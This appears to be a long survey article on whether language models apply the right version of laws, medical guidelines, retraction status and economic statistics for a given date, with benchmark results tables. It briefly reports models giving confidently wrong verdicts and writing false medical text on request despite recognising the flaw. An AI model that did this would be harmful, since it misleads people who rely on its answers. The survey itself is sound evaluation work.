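1. Find the event that matters. It is the officer's order, so the as-of date is 3 March 2017, whenever the case reaches court.
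2. Find the provision, which is Section 81a of the Code of Criminal Procedure.
3. Find the version in force on that date. It reserved the decision for a judge, unless the delay would endanger the investigation.
4. Apply it to the facts. A judge was available, so asking would not have endangered anything.
5. Conclude that the order was unlawful.

A new version took effect on 24 August 2017. It lets the police order a blood sample themselves for certain traffic offences, including drink-driving. A model that skips the third step and uses the current text will conclude that the order was lawful. It will cite the right section of the right statute, and the rest of its reasoning may be sound.

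(The question calls the day of the stop a Tuesday. It was a Friday, which makes no difference to the answer but is a reminder that a machine wrote the question.)

In 113 questions, including this one, the answer depends on an earlier version of a single provision. Another 84 involve several provisions, at least one of them in an earlier version. The remaining 115 test for outdated knowledge, using amendments made after the models' training cutoffs. In one of these, a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. Until the end of 2024 the objection had to be in writing and signed, but since January 2025 an email has been enough.

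Prior and colleagues tested each model from memory, with web search, and with two kinds of retrieval, in which software looks up documents and adds them to the prompt. A second AI model graded the answers, and its grades agreed closely with a legal expert's on a sample of 192. The table shows the share of answers that reached the correct outcome. The last column shows results for retrieval that searches by similarity of meaning.

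| Questions | Model | From memory | Web search | Retrieval filtered by date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amended after the cutoff | ChatGPT-5.1 | 40.0% | 47.0% | 83.5% |
| Amended after the cutoff | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24.3% | 63.5% | 87.0% |
| Earlier version governs | ChatGPT-5.2 | 49.6% | 46.9% | 72.6% |
| Earlier version governs | Claude Opus 4.5 | 35.4% | 63.7% | 78.8% |
| Earlier version governs | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37.2% | 39.8% | 50.4% |

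The memory scores partly overstate what the models know, because many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer and guessing alone would often succeed. ChatGPT-5.1 reached the correct outcome on 40% of the recent amendments, but the grader gave none of those answers full marks for reasoning. The instructions, however, lowered the scores. They told models to rely only on the legal texts supplied and to decline if these were insufficient, although the memory test supplied no texts. Claude Opus 4.5 declined 25 of the 113 questions about earlier versions.

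The evidence that these models prefer newer law is weaker than in the Chinese study. ChatGPT-5.2 applied the right version in only 34.5% of its answers from memory, and Claude Opus 4.5 in 15.0%. But the test had no matching questions where the familiar, current law was the right one to apply, so it is unclear how many errors came from preferring the new version and how many from poor knowledge of German law.

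Prior and colleagues looked for a recency effect by splitting the questions that depend on earlier versions of a statute at October 2014. Models did slightly better on the later half in most conditions, by about 0.04–0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, but this could easily be chance. The difference was significant only with web search, where it was 0.20–0.24. The researchers suspect that search engines favour newer pages and so return the current statute even when a question concerns an old one. They describe their evidence for a recency bias within the models as mixed.

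### Searching only the law of the day

In the German study's retrieval system, software finds the as-of date in the question by matching text patterns, and the model names the statute that applies. The system then discards every version that was not in force on that date, searches the rest, and gives the model the full text of the best matches. For the blood sample, this leaves only the version of Section 81a from before August 2017, so the system never gives the model the current one.

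Another form of the system, in which the model chose provisions from the statute's table of contents instead of searching by meaning, did about equally well. Removing the date filter greatly reduced accuracy on the questions the researchers rechecked. The search method therefore seems to matter less than which versions of the law the system can find.

The results probably show retrieval at its best. Prior and colleagues built the questions from a database of dated German statutes, so a system that searches such a database will have the answer available. In everyday legal work, the old text may be hard to obtain. Germany has no official, machine-readable collection of past versions, so the researchers used a private website.

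*NitiBench+* is a larger test, with 1,670 questions from decisions of three Thai courts. In one case from 2014, a woman claimed a social security payment after her sister died without a spouse, children or parents. The law at the time didn't include siblings among the heirs, so the court rejected her claim. An amendment in 2015 added them. A model reached the same result as the court when given the 1999 text, which was in force in 2014, but awarded the woman the payment when given the current text.

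Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 13 openly available models the relevant provisions in either the old or the current version, and graded their answers on the Thai bar examination's 0-to-10 scale. The models scored an average of 0.25 points higher with the old version than with the current one where the legislature had amended a provision, and 0.79 points higher where it had repealed one. Where the text hadn't changed, the average scores differed by only 0.01.

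Many of the amended provisions changed only in wording. For instance, a 2025 reform of the rule on dividing property after a divorce replaced "the man and the woman" with "each spouse" but kept the equal shares. Reading the current text instead of the old one did not lower scores on the 331 questions of this kind, but it lowered them by 0.45 points on the 428 where the rule itself had changed. Even then, it seldom reversed the verdict. Across all amended provisions, reading the old text raised the share of verdicts that agreed with the court by only 1.6 percentage points, and most of the gain in score came from better reasoning.

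Filtering by date helped less when the models had to search for themselves, raising scores by 0.11 for amended provisions and 0.47 for repealed ones. A search limited to the law then in force only found the provisions the court had used 48% of the time, compared with 40% for a search of current law. Gains were largest for models that searched often, and models that rarely searched gained nothing.

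A system can also fail by searching without a date. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026) reports that AI search agents seldom include a date when they look up Chinese law. In the paper, a small agent trained with reinforcement learning to include dates beat the alternatives by 58–80% on a measure of whether answers used the law of the right period.

None of these systems identifies which date determines the applicable law. The blood-sample question mentions only the date that governs, but a real tenancy dispute may involve a lease signed in 2019, a renewal in 2023, a change in the deposit cap in 2026 and a lawsuit a few months later. Someone has to work out which of these events determines the applicable law before a date filter can help, and Huang and colleagues point out that retrieval alone can't do this. Their hint about timing and the date filter solve different parts of the problem, so a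 good system would probably need both.

### When models keep the old rule

Evidence from India points the other way. Indian courts once had discretion over whether to order specific performance, which makes someone carry out a contract instead of paying damages. A 2018 amendment made it the normal remedy, with exceptions. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Perplexity and Meta AI on 60 anonymised contract disputes in early 2026. Accuracy was 80–100% on settled subjects such as offer and acceptance. On the ten disputes about specific performance and the amendment, ChatGPT got seven right, Perplexity six and Meta AI five.

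The systems often applied the rule from before 2018, and did so confidently. In nearly a third of the 60 cases, Meta AI gave the wrong verdict and rated its certainty at 9 or 10 out of 10. The amendment was years old when the systems were tested, so a training cutoff can't explain the errors. The explanation John and colleagues propose, "precedent overfitting", is a case of the volume effect in which decades of older court judgments outweigh a newer statute.

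Ten questions are too few to establish this. Each answer changes a system's accuracy by ten percentage points, and the researchers couldn't inspect the training data. Some of the law was also unsettled. India's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the amendment didn't apply to earlier contracts, then recalled that judgment in 2024. John and colleagues say that a reliable system should have pointed out the uncertainty, but they had prompted the systems to give a definitive verdict as a Supreme Court judge.

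*LawShift*, a benchmark of statutory amendments, tests whether models' legal reasoning changes when the statute does. According to a summary in *TW-LegalBench* (2026), leading models kept relying on outdated concepts from their training data.

The Indian and Chinese results may both be correct, because the legal changes were so different. China replaced most of its civil law in one day with a code that has a new name, and its courts have cited that code ever since. A large share of the Chinese legal text online probably now concerns the Code. India changed one remedy within an older body of law, and most judgments about that remedy date from before the change. Both results would follow if models favour the version that appeared most often in their training data. Nobody has counted the documents for either country, so this is a guess. It also doesn't fully explain the Chinese results, since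 a reminder about timing wouldn't change how often each version appeared in training.

The tests also differ in design. The Indian questions about specific performance mainly test whether a system applies the new rule after a reform. Few of them could reveal the opposite error, which is applying the new rule to a case that the old rule still governs. The Chinese test covered both errors, and very few of the systems' answers wrongly applied the old rule.

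### Decisions that later courts overruled

In case law, a model may treat an overruled precedent as good law. In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) tested five models on 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases from 1789 to 2025, each made up of a decision and what it overruled. They gave the models the full text of the later decision and asked which case or cases it had overruled. The table shows the two best models' results by the date of the later decision.

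| Date of overruling decision | Pairs | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1810–1881 | 17 | 35.3% | 64.7% |
| 1882–1953 | 65 | 53.8% | 72.3% |
| 1954–2025 | 154 | 82.5% | 74.7% |

GPT-5 clearly does better on more recent decisions. The evidence for Gemini is thin because the oldest group has only 17 pairs, and two more correct answers there would have erased its deficit. Zhang and colleagues attribute the pattern to training on mostly modern legal text, which leaves models less familiar with nineteenth-century vocabulary and citation styles.

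This is a weakness with old documents, not a preference for new rules. The test measured reading rather than recall, because the answer was in the prompt. GPT-5 and Gemini also understood the order of the cases. When the question was reversed to ask whether the earlier case had overruled the later one, both correctly answered no in all 236 pairs.

An older study, *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024), tested what GPT-4 and three other models of the time remembered about randomly chosen federal cases. The models gave false answers to 58–88% of questions with checkable answers. On Supreme Court cases, they made up the least about decisions from 1953 to 1969, and the most about the oldest and newest ones. This doesn't fit a simple preference for recent law, which should have made the models most accurate on the newest cases. The pattern looks more like the effect of accumulated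 writing, since judges and scholars have had decades to discuss the cases of the 1950s and 1960s.

Prominence had a similar effect. The models made fewer errors about the Supreme Court than about lower courts, and errors fell sharply for the most cited tenth of Supreme Court cases. Repetition and authority coincide here, because lawyers cite important decisions more often. All four models are long obsolete, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models.

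Dahl and colleagues also asked models in which year the Supreme Court had overruled certain cases that it has never overruled. Most of the models often supplied a year instead of correcting the question. This suggests that a rumour can also enter an answer through the user's question. If a tenant asks "since the deposit cap fell to one month, can I get the rest back?", a model that accepts the false premise will repeat the error, whatever it learned in training.

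### Law compared with what people say about it

The Chinese, German, Thai and Indian tests all compare one official text with another. They are good evidence that models can favor newer versions or rely on outdated ones, but they can't show whether differing descriptions in newspapers or forums would lead a model to abandon a rule still in force.

The closest test of whether models apply the governing rule uses US Supreme Court cases. In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025) asked eight models for their views on 32 cases about subjects such as abortion and voting rights. One question was whether states can prohibit religious gatherings during a pandemic despite the constitutional right to practise religion freely. The researchers compared the models' answers with a survey of the American public and with five training corpora.

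The researchers searched the training corpora by keyword for documents on each case. A search on lethal injection, for example, returned 206 documents from Dolma, the corpus used to train the first OLMo models. Another AI model then rated how strongly each document supported or opposed the Court's decision. The models' answers closely matched the leanings of the training text and showed no strong link to the survey.

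Xu and colleagues therefore have evidence that models pick up opinions about the law from their training data. But they prompted the models with "What do you think?" rather than asking what the Court had decided. A model could adopt the view of many articles hostile to a ruling and still state the ruling correctly. The study also didn't separate recent documents from older ones, and only the two OLMo models were trained on exactly the corpus the researchers examined.

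Other evidence suggests that models give great weight to official-looking text, at least when it is in the prompt. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) asked models how European Union laws affect one another, for example whether one repeals another. Supplying the correct legal texts greatly improved the answers. When the researchers changed the date on which a law took effect or the area it covered, accuracy fell far below what the models had achieved from memory. The models relied too readily on text that looked official, which is almost the reverse of preferring commentary. However, the test included no commentary, so it didn't compare the two directly.

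Nobody seems to have compared models' statements of legal doctrine with press or popular accounts of the same doctrine. Legal scholars have done some of the groundwork in a field called folk jurisprudence, which *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) describes as mapping how ordinary people understand legal concepts and measuring where they differ from lawyers. Long-standing rules that the public commonly gets wrong would make good test questions, as long as the questions are about what the law is and not what the model thinks of it.

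## In medicine, do models follow current guidelines or older ones?

When a question names a guideline and its year, the best models usually choose the current recommendation. They do less well on the newest guidelines, and much worse when asked what a superseded guideline recommended. They also seldom recognise that a journal has withdrawn a paper. There is less evidence on popular health myths, and it is mixed. Many people depend on these answers. According to *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), OpenAI reports that over 230 million people use ChatGPT for health and wellness advice each week.

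### How medicine revises its advice

Medical bodies are supposed to change their advice because the evidence has changed, whereas a parliament can change a deposit cap because it wants to. Much of that evidence reaches medical bodies through systematic reviews, in which researchers set a question, look for every relevant study, judge how reliable each one is and combine the results. Cochrane, an international organisation that specialises in these reviews, updates many of them as new trials appear. Professional societies and health agencies write clinical guidelines and issue new versions from time to time.

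*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) cites earlier research showing that 20–30% of Cochrane reviews change their conclusions over time. In 2011, for example, a Cochrane review found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. That was a fair reading of the evidence at the time, but it is now out of date. The 2019 update concluded that the antibiotics may reduce the risk, though the benefit may be small and doctors must weigh it against the risk of resistant bacteria.

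### Reviews that changed their verdict

Vladika and colleagues collected the abstracts of Cochrane reviews from 2000 to January 2024. They had GPT-4o mini turn each review's objective into a question and its conclusion into one of three verdicts: supported, refuted or not enough information. This produced MedRevQA, a set of 16,501 questions. Cochrane reviewed 1,535 of the research questions more than once, and the verdict changed for 512 of them. The researchers checked all 512 by hand and made them into a second set, MedChangeQA.

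They then asked eight models, released between August 2023 and January 2025, to give the verdicts from memory. On the 512 changed questions, the models gave the outdated verdict in 32.0–40.6% of their answers. Vladika and colleagues describe this as "consistent reliance on outdated knowledge across all models", though a model choosing at random among the three verdicts would give the outdated one about 33% of the time. OLMo 2 (32.0%) and Llama 3.3 (32.2%) were slightly below that.

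DeepSeek-V3 (40.6%), GPT-4o (39.4%) and Mistral 24B (38.7%) were too far above 33% for luck to be a likely explanation. A tendency to give one verdict more often than the others could still explain these results, because the mix of verdicts differs between the outdated and latest sets. "Not enough information" was the outdated verdict for 237 questions but the latest verdict for only 160. The table shows how often a model with no medical knowledge would match each set.

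| How the model answers | Matches the outdated verdict | Matches the latest verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Always "supported" | 29.7% | 43.2% |
| Always "refuted" | 24.0% | 25.6% |
| Always "not enough information" | 46.3% | 31.3% |
| At random | 33.3% | 33.3% |

A cautious model would therefore look outdated even if its training data contained no reviews, while a model that tends to answer yes would look up to date.

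The researchers also compared the models' answers with both sets of verdicts using the F1 score. For each verdict, F1 combines precision $P$, the share of the model's uses of that verdict that are right, with recall $R$, the share of questions with that verdict that the model finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Each score is an average over the three verdicts, so a model can't score well by always giving the same answer. Six of the eight models matched the outdated verdicts better than the latest ones, but by at most 4.8 points out of 100. Llama 3.3 matched the latest verdicts better by 7.4 points. All scores were between 26.0 and 36.3, and random guessing would score about 33. These models therefore seem to have learned little about either verdict, which makes the test weak evidence that they retained the old one.

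The models' explanations are better evidence. When Vladika and colleagues read many of them, outdated references were the most common reason for a wrong verdict, and some models cited Cochrane reviews that were a decade old. On the full set of 16,501 questions, average scores across five models were also lower for questions from every year after 2016 than for those from any year before it. Vladika and colleagues put all the models' training cutoffs in 2023, so a cutoff could explain poor results for 2023 and 2024 but not for 2018.

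### Counting the reviews in a training corpus

To explain the decline, Vladika and colleagues searched Dolma, an open corpus of about 3 trillion tokens, for the title of every review in MedRevQA. The average number of mentions fell almost steadily from the oldest reviews to the newest. The researchers suggest that models learn the older reviews better because those reviews have had more time to spread across the web, which would be another example of the volume effect.

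A direct test of the main claim needs this kind of count, but this one covers mentions of review titles rather than verdicts. A Cochrane review often keeps its title when updated, so a mention of the review on antibiotics may refer to the 2011 or the 2019 version. A page can also cite a review without repeating its conclusion. Vladika and colleagues name Dolma as the training corpus of OLMo 2, which had the lowest share of outdated verdicts among the eight models. If older reviews dominate its training text, their influence doesn't show in its answers to the 512 changed questions.

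### Current guidelines and their predecessors

A test based on guidelines gives a clearer result. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected more than 20,000 guideline articles and used AI models to link each guideline to earlier versions by the same organisation on the same topic. For example, a Korean medical society changed its obesity guideline between 2018 and 2024 as new drugs became available. The researchers used the differences between versions to build TempoMed-Bench, a set of 721 multiple-choice questions.

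Each question names a guideline and its year and has five options: the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible but wrong alternatives, and "I don't know". The researchers asked every question three times with the options in different orders. The table shows six of the 14 models.

| Model | Current recommendation | Outdated recommendation | Either wrong alternative | "I don't know" or unusable answer |
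|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71.11% | 16.85% | 3.06% | 8.98% |
| GPT-5 | 70.69% | 15.05% | 2.87% | 11.39% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 57.51% | 22.98% | 14.98% | 4.53% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.92% | 25.29% | 14.01% | 5.77% |
| MedGemma 27B | 53.68% | 15.58% | 6.33% | 24.41% |
| GPT-4o | 44.95% | 7.59% | 1.67% | 45.79% |

The three wrong options are the outdated recommendation and two invented alternatives, so a model that guessed at random among them would choose the outdated one in a third of its errors. GPT-5 chose it in 84% of its errors, and all 14 models chose it in more than half of theirs. This is much better evidence than MedChangeQA that models retain outdated advice. It may still exaggerate the effect, because an AI model wrote the alternatives, and advice that doctors once followed may sound more plausible than advice invented for a test.

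Even so, GPT-5 chose the current recommendation nearly five times as often as the outdated one, though a substantial minority of its answers were outdated.

When Guan and colleagues sorted the questions by the year of the current guideline, accuracy declined steadily as the guidelines got newer, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff. They suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in the training text. Other researchers have found a similar decline before the cutoff in models' knowledge of news and new words. But Guan and colleagues didn't check whether questions about newer guidelines are harder in other ways.

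### Asking what an old guideline recommended

The same researchers then changed the year in each question to that of the earlier guideline, which made the outdated option the correct one. Accuracy fell to between 25.37% and 53.89% of the same models' accuracy on current guidelines. In one comparison, GPT-4.1 correctly answered 78.1% of the questions on current recommendations and 27.35% of those on historical ones. Guessing among the four options in each medical question would give 25%.

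A lawyer in a malpractice case may need to know what a guideline recommended in 2016, when the patient was treated. A model that answers with the 2024 guideline makes the same kind of error as one that applies current law to the German blood sample from 2017.

Guan and colleagues ran a smaller test of whether models' answers reflect when the advice changed. They took pairs of old and new recommendations and asked models, for each year from 2000 to 2026, whether each recommendation agreed with the guideline then in force. A model answering correctly would accept the old recommendation until the year of the update and the new one from then on. GPT-5 did this in only 3.64% of cases, and in 78.18% its answers changed irregularly from year to year. In 12.73% it accepted the new recommendation and rejected the old one for every year, but it never did the opposite, accepting the old one and rejecting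 the new one throughout.

The test is very strict, because each pair needed 54 answers that formed a recognisable pattern. The percentages also imply only about 55 pairs. The ideal pattern has the model accept the old recommendation as far back as 2000, even if the society issued its first guideline in 2012. A model that correctly rejected the recommendation for the years before 2012 might therefore lose marks.

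The researchers gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 two sets of tools for searching the medical literature, ToolUniverse and Biomni, but these helped less than one might expect.

| Model | Tools | Current guidelines | Historical guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | None | 78.1% | 27.35% |
| GPT-4.1 | ToolUniverse | 76.9% | 30.93% |
| GPT-4.1 | Biomni | 79.20% | 29.56% |
| GPT-5 | None | 79.7% | 37.73% |
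| GPT-5 | ToolUniverse | 85.3% | 51.87% |
| GPT-5 | Biomni | 76.55% | 43.62% |

The effect of searching ranged from a loss of 3.15 points to a gain of 14.14. The scores without tools are higher than those in the main test, probably because the researchers excluded unusable and "I don't know" answers. Excluding them would raise GPT-5's 70.69% to about 79.8%.

In one reported failure, the model found the right guideline but still answered wrongly because a general web search had added conflicting documents. The better tools helped GPT-5 most on historical guidelines, where its memory was weakest, but even with them it got almost half of those questions wrong.

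### Why models can be weak on both new and old guidance

Models know newer guidelines less well than older ones, yet they do worst on the oldest versions. Both can be true because the results come from different comparisons. The decline by year is across guidelines on different topics, all of them current, while the sharp drop on historical questions is between two versions of the same guideline.

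Models are less accurate on newer guidelines because people have had less time to write about them. If a heart society replaced its guideline in 2013 and a kidney society replaced its guideline in 2025, then by 2026 doctors, hospitals and patients would have been writing about the heart society's current advice for 13 years and the kidney society's for one. A model would therefore answer questions about the heart society's current advice more accurately.

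A model asked what the heart society recommended in 2005 may have been trained on plenty of old pages that contain the answer, but most of them probably state the advice as simple fact ("patients should take this drug") without naming the guideline or its year. The model therefore has little to connect the advice with 2005, and it gives the more familiar 2013 version instead.

Guan and colleagues raise another possibility, that models forget historical knowledge during training. Their data could help distinguish this explanation from familiarity. If familiarity determines what models recall, they should recall a superseded guideline best when its replacement is very new, as in the kidney example. The age of the replacement should make little difference if training erases older knowledge.

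### When the model has the text

Models can also fall short when they don't have to rely on memory. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, built a benchmark called ChronoEvo from 1,709 revisions to guideline recommendations. They gave 14 models the old recommendation with evidence from the new guideline and asked for updated advice. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of cases and gave clinically correct advice in 91.6%, but included everything important about the revision in only 77.9%.

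Most of the failures don't seem to come from following the old guideline. Qwen3-4B, a small model that Zeng and colleagues studied in detail, fully incorporated only 58.5% of the revisions, but it kept outdated content in just 5.9% of its answers. Other common errors were leaving out a condition, such as which patients the new advice covers, and misstating the strength of the recommendation. Telling the model to prioritize the new evidence cut outdated content to 4.3% but barely changed the share of complete answers.

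The omissions can be serious. Two clinicians assessed 300 of the answers and judged 144 incomplete, including 61 that were also clinically wrong. GPT-5 both extracted the revisions and graded most of the results, so the same errors could affect both steps. However, the clinicians found an even larger gap than GPT-5 did between recognising a change and applying it fully.

Systematic reviewers have a harder task because the studies they read often disagree. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models on MedEvidence, a benchmark of 284 questions based on 100 Cochrane reviews. The models received the studies behind the reviews, but not the reviews themselves. One question is whether closing a hole in the heart with a device prevents strokes better than drugs do, and the review found no difference. The best model,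 DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers' conclusions 62.4% of the time.

DeepSeek V3 was right in 92.45% of cases when every study agreed with the review, but in only 41.21% when none did. Reviewers may reach a different conclusion from the studies when those studies are small or badly designed. Polzak and colleagues conclude that models aren't sceptical enough of weak studies. If so, many poor studies could mislead a model much as many posts about deposits could. But the method accounts for part of the gap, because DeepSeek V3 also decided whether each study agreed with the review. When no study "agreed", it had therefore already failed on each study separately. Models in general were also reluctant to answer that an effect was uncertain.

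It is unclear whether models can judge how strong medical evidence is. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) asked open models to grade the support for clinical claims on a four-level scale. The median accuracy was 22.2%, slightly worse than the 25% expected from guessing. But most of the claims were single sentences from trial reports, and the answer key came from an automatic ranking of the trials' quality, so a doctor who saw only the sentence would often have to guess too.

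### Papers that journals have withdrawn

A journal retracts a paper when it finds that the paper's results are unreliable or its authors broke the rules. A retraction is an institutional fact with an exact date, and a model must weigh it against everything people wrote about the paper before then.

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 papers from various fields, taken from a list of the retracted papers with the most social media attention. Journals had retracted all of them before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' cutoffs. The models still classified 82–88% as not retracted.

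The models had learned something about retractions, since they correctly identified 12–18% of retracted papers and wrongly called only about 0.1% of ordinary papers retracted. Even when they were right about a retraction, the reasons they gave for it were usually partly or completely wrong.

The result may not be a case of popular claims outweighing an official correction. When a model answered that a paper had not been retracted, it often gave the reason that the title and abstract didn't mention a retraction. Thelwall infers that the models had scanned the text in the prompt instead of using what they had learned in training. He also notes that their training data probably mentioned many of these retractions more than once. Nobody counted how many pages repeated each paper's findings and how many reported its retraction.

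*AI misuse of retracted literature* tested three chatbots with questions based on 93 retracted stem cell papers. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on retracted papers, Grok 3 based 53, and DeepSeek based one. ChatGPT was also the best at identifying which paper a question came from, so DeepSeek's low number may be because it lacked information about the papers, not because it avoided retracted work.

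Products built for research are not clearly better than general chatbots. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* tested nine free tools. ChatGPT 5 did best, handling 8 of 15 retracted papers correctly. Consensus, SciSpace and ScienceOS, which their makers market to scientists, never gave a fully correct set of answers.

### Health claims that are popular online

Widely circulated false health claims that medical bodies reject are the closest medical equivalent of the deposit rumour. The best-known is that vaccines cause autism. KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public's Uncertainty* (2025) reports that 63% of American adults polled in April 2025 had heard the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine has been proven to cause autism. If repetition alone decided what models state, they should often repeat this claim.

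In medicine, language models don't seem to give recent commentary more weight than lasting institutional facts. In an interview in Vaccines Today's *Vaccine information*, the researcher Fernández-Pichel says GPT-4 answered a health question clearly and correctly, although 10–15% of the models' answers to health questions were inaccurate.

A broader audit, described in BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* (2026), had a similar result for vaccines. In February 2025, researchers asked five chatbots 50 questions each and rated half of the 250 answers problematic, meaning they could plausibly lead someone to an ineffective treatment or to harm. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, and worst on stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance.

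People have probably corrected false claims about vaccines, like the best-known myths in TruthfulQA, far more often than false claims about food supplements or stem cell clinics, which could explain the difference. A simpler explanation is that the evidence on nutrition and athletic performance is less settled, which makes bad answers more likely.

The audit can't show how often ordinary users get bad advice, because the researchers worded the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation. *When Helpfulness Backfires* found that models will sometimes write false medical text on request even when they have the knowledge to recognise that the request is flawed. A false answer to a loaded question is therefore weak evidence that training on popular claims has changed what a model treats as true.

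*When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) tested 178 people in Spain and GPT-4, Claude and Gemini on 28 statements about autism, some true and some myths. The models endorsed the myths significantly more often than the people did. The common myths that autistic people lack empathy and can't form relationships have attracted far fewer public corrections than the vaccine claim, which may be why the models did badly on them.

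But the myths are not recent, and some resemble how specialists once described autism. A model could have learned them from old textbooks as easily as from forums, so the study, like TruthfulQA, can't show that recent discourse is the cause.

Models accepted false medical claims in a prompt more often when the claims came from hospital discharge notes than from social media posts, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). Researchers tested 20 models on both kinds of text. The discharge notes were real, but the researchers had inserted one false recommendation into each, according to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation*.

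That is the opposite of what we would expect if models favored fashionable opinion, and it is consistent with the finding that models rely too readily on official-looking legal texts. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because a single false line in an otherwise accurate hospital document is harder to spot than a familiar internet myth.

### When the older advice is wrong

Favouring long-established advice would not necessarily make a model safer. Tayebi Arasteh's collection of claims includes 395 medical reversals, which are standard practices that a randomised trial later overturned. For instance, doctors prescribed hormone therapy to protect older women from heart disease until a large trial published in 2002 found no such protection. Before a reversal, the guideline, the textbooks and most web pages may all give advice that doesn't work, while the critics are a minority writing in recent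 journals and blogs.

The newest official text can also be wrong. On 19 November 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its page on vaccine safety. The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC's inaccurate vaccine claims* reports that the revised page stated that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" is not based on evidence. The scientific consensus had not changed. A model trained to trust the latest official page could therefore mislead parents about vaccines while reporting the CDC's position correctly. A model trained before the change would present the CDC's earlier position as current, but that position still matches the scientific consensus.

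The CDC page would therefore be useful for comparing models with training cutoffs before and after the change. If newer models differed only in their description of what the page states, they would have learned the agency's new position without adopting it. If they also changed their answer on whether vaccines cause autism, they would be following either the agency or the commentary on its decision.

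## In economics, do models keep past data and expert consensus apart from later talk?

Models only partly separate past data and expert consensus from later talk. They can recall many official statistics, but they mix figures published at different times, and knowledge of later events affects their answers about earlier dates. When told to answer as economists, recent models usually come close to the most common view on a panel of leading economists, but they do worse where the economists disagree. No published study seems to test whether models' answers on economic questions follow recent commentary.

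### One quarter, two official figures

Statistical agencies publish a first figure within weeks and revise it later, as more data arrive or their methods change. So the question "how fast did the US economy grow in the third quarter of 2012?" has at least two correct answers. A historian asking why the central bank cut interest rates needs the first release, because that is what people knew at the time. A historian asking how deep a recession was needs the revised figure, which is the best estimate of what happened. Both figures are institutional facts, as long as it is clear which one the question is about.

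In *Total Recall?*, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) tested how well Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 model, recalls such figures without search. They asked for the quarterly values of four US statistics back to the 1940s, put each question ten times and averaged the replies. The table shows the typical error in percentage points, measured as

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(y_t-\hat{y}_t)^2}$$

where $y_t$ is the revised official figure for quarter $t$ and $\hat{y}_t$ is the model's answer. GDP, or gross domestic product, is the total value of what a country produces.

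| Decade | Unemployment | Inflation | GDP growth | Growth of industrial production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940s | 0.67 | 1.41 | 4.37 | 14.66 |
| 1970s | 0.27 | 1.19 | 3.54 | 7.59 |
| 1990s | 0.08 | 0.23 | 1.12 | 3.74 |
| 2010s | 0.07 | 0.15 | 1.07 | 2.60 |

The model recalled unemployment closely throughout and inflation very well from the 1990s on. Its recall of GDP and industrial production looks much worse, partly because those two columns measure growth over one quarter at an annual rate, which multiplies any miss by about four. But the model also had a real weakness on these two measures, since it followed recessions and recoveries but missed many of the swings from one quarter to the next.

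The errors are smaller for recent decades, perhaps because there is more online text about them. But the economy also became steadier, so even a rough average of neighbouring quarters would have been more accurate in the 2010s than in the 1950s.

The improvement reversed just before the April 2024 training cutoff, and most of the errors roughly doubled within a year. Crane and colleagues suggest this happened because people had written less about the latest months, which would also explain the similar declines for news events and new words.

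### An answer between two official numbers

Crane and colleagues also asked about GDP growth in two ways, once for the figure as first released and once for the figure after all revisions. They compared both sets of answers with both official series for 1980–2019. If the model had kept the releases apart, each set of answers would have followed only the matching series. Instead, both sets were blends. When the researchers treated the answers as a weighted average of the two series, they got these weights:

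| What the question asked for | Weight on the first release | Weight on the revised figure |
|---|---|---|
| Revised figure | 41% | 59% |
| First release | 66% | 34% |

Suppose an agency first reported growth of 2.0% for some quarter and later revised it to 3.0%, with no figure in between. With these weights, a model asked for the revised figure would answer

$$0.41 \times 2.0 + 0.59 \times 3.0 \approx 2.6$$

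and a model asked for the first release would answer about 2.3%. The agency never published either number. A reader who checked 2.6% against the official record would find no source for it, old or new.

Averaging the replies hides whether the model blends two figures within each reply or switches between them across replies. Ten replies of 2.6% have the same mean as six replies of 3.0% and four of 2.0%. In the second case, the model would be switching between two real figures, much as frequency matching would predict. Someone who asked only once would get an official figure, but it might be the wrong one.

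In this test, the model made both errors about dates. Its answers about revised figures drew on earlier ones (staleness), and its answers about first releases drew on later ones (newer-version preference). A likely reason is that much of the text about GDP doesn't make clear which release it means.

The volume of news coverage may lead the model to favour superseded official figures over current ones, because newspapers report first releases widely and seldom mention revisions. For the 2010s, the model's typical error was 0.55 points on first releases and 1.07 on revised figures. Crane and colleagues suggest that online news since 2000 may have tipped the training text towards first releases. However, nobody has counted the articles, and the model was slightly better on revised figures for the 1980s and 1990s. It also gave the revised figure more weight when asked for it, so it still drew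 on the official record despite the press coverage.

### Later events in answers about earlier dates

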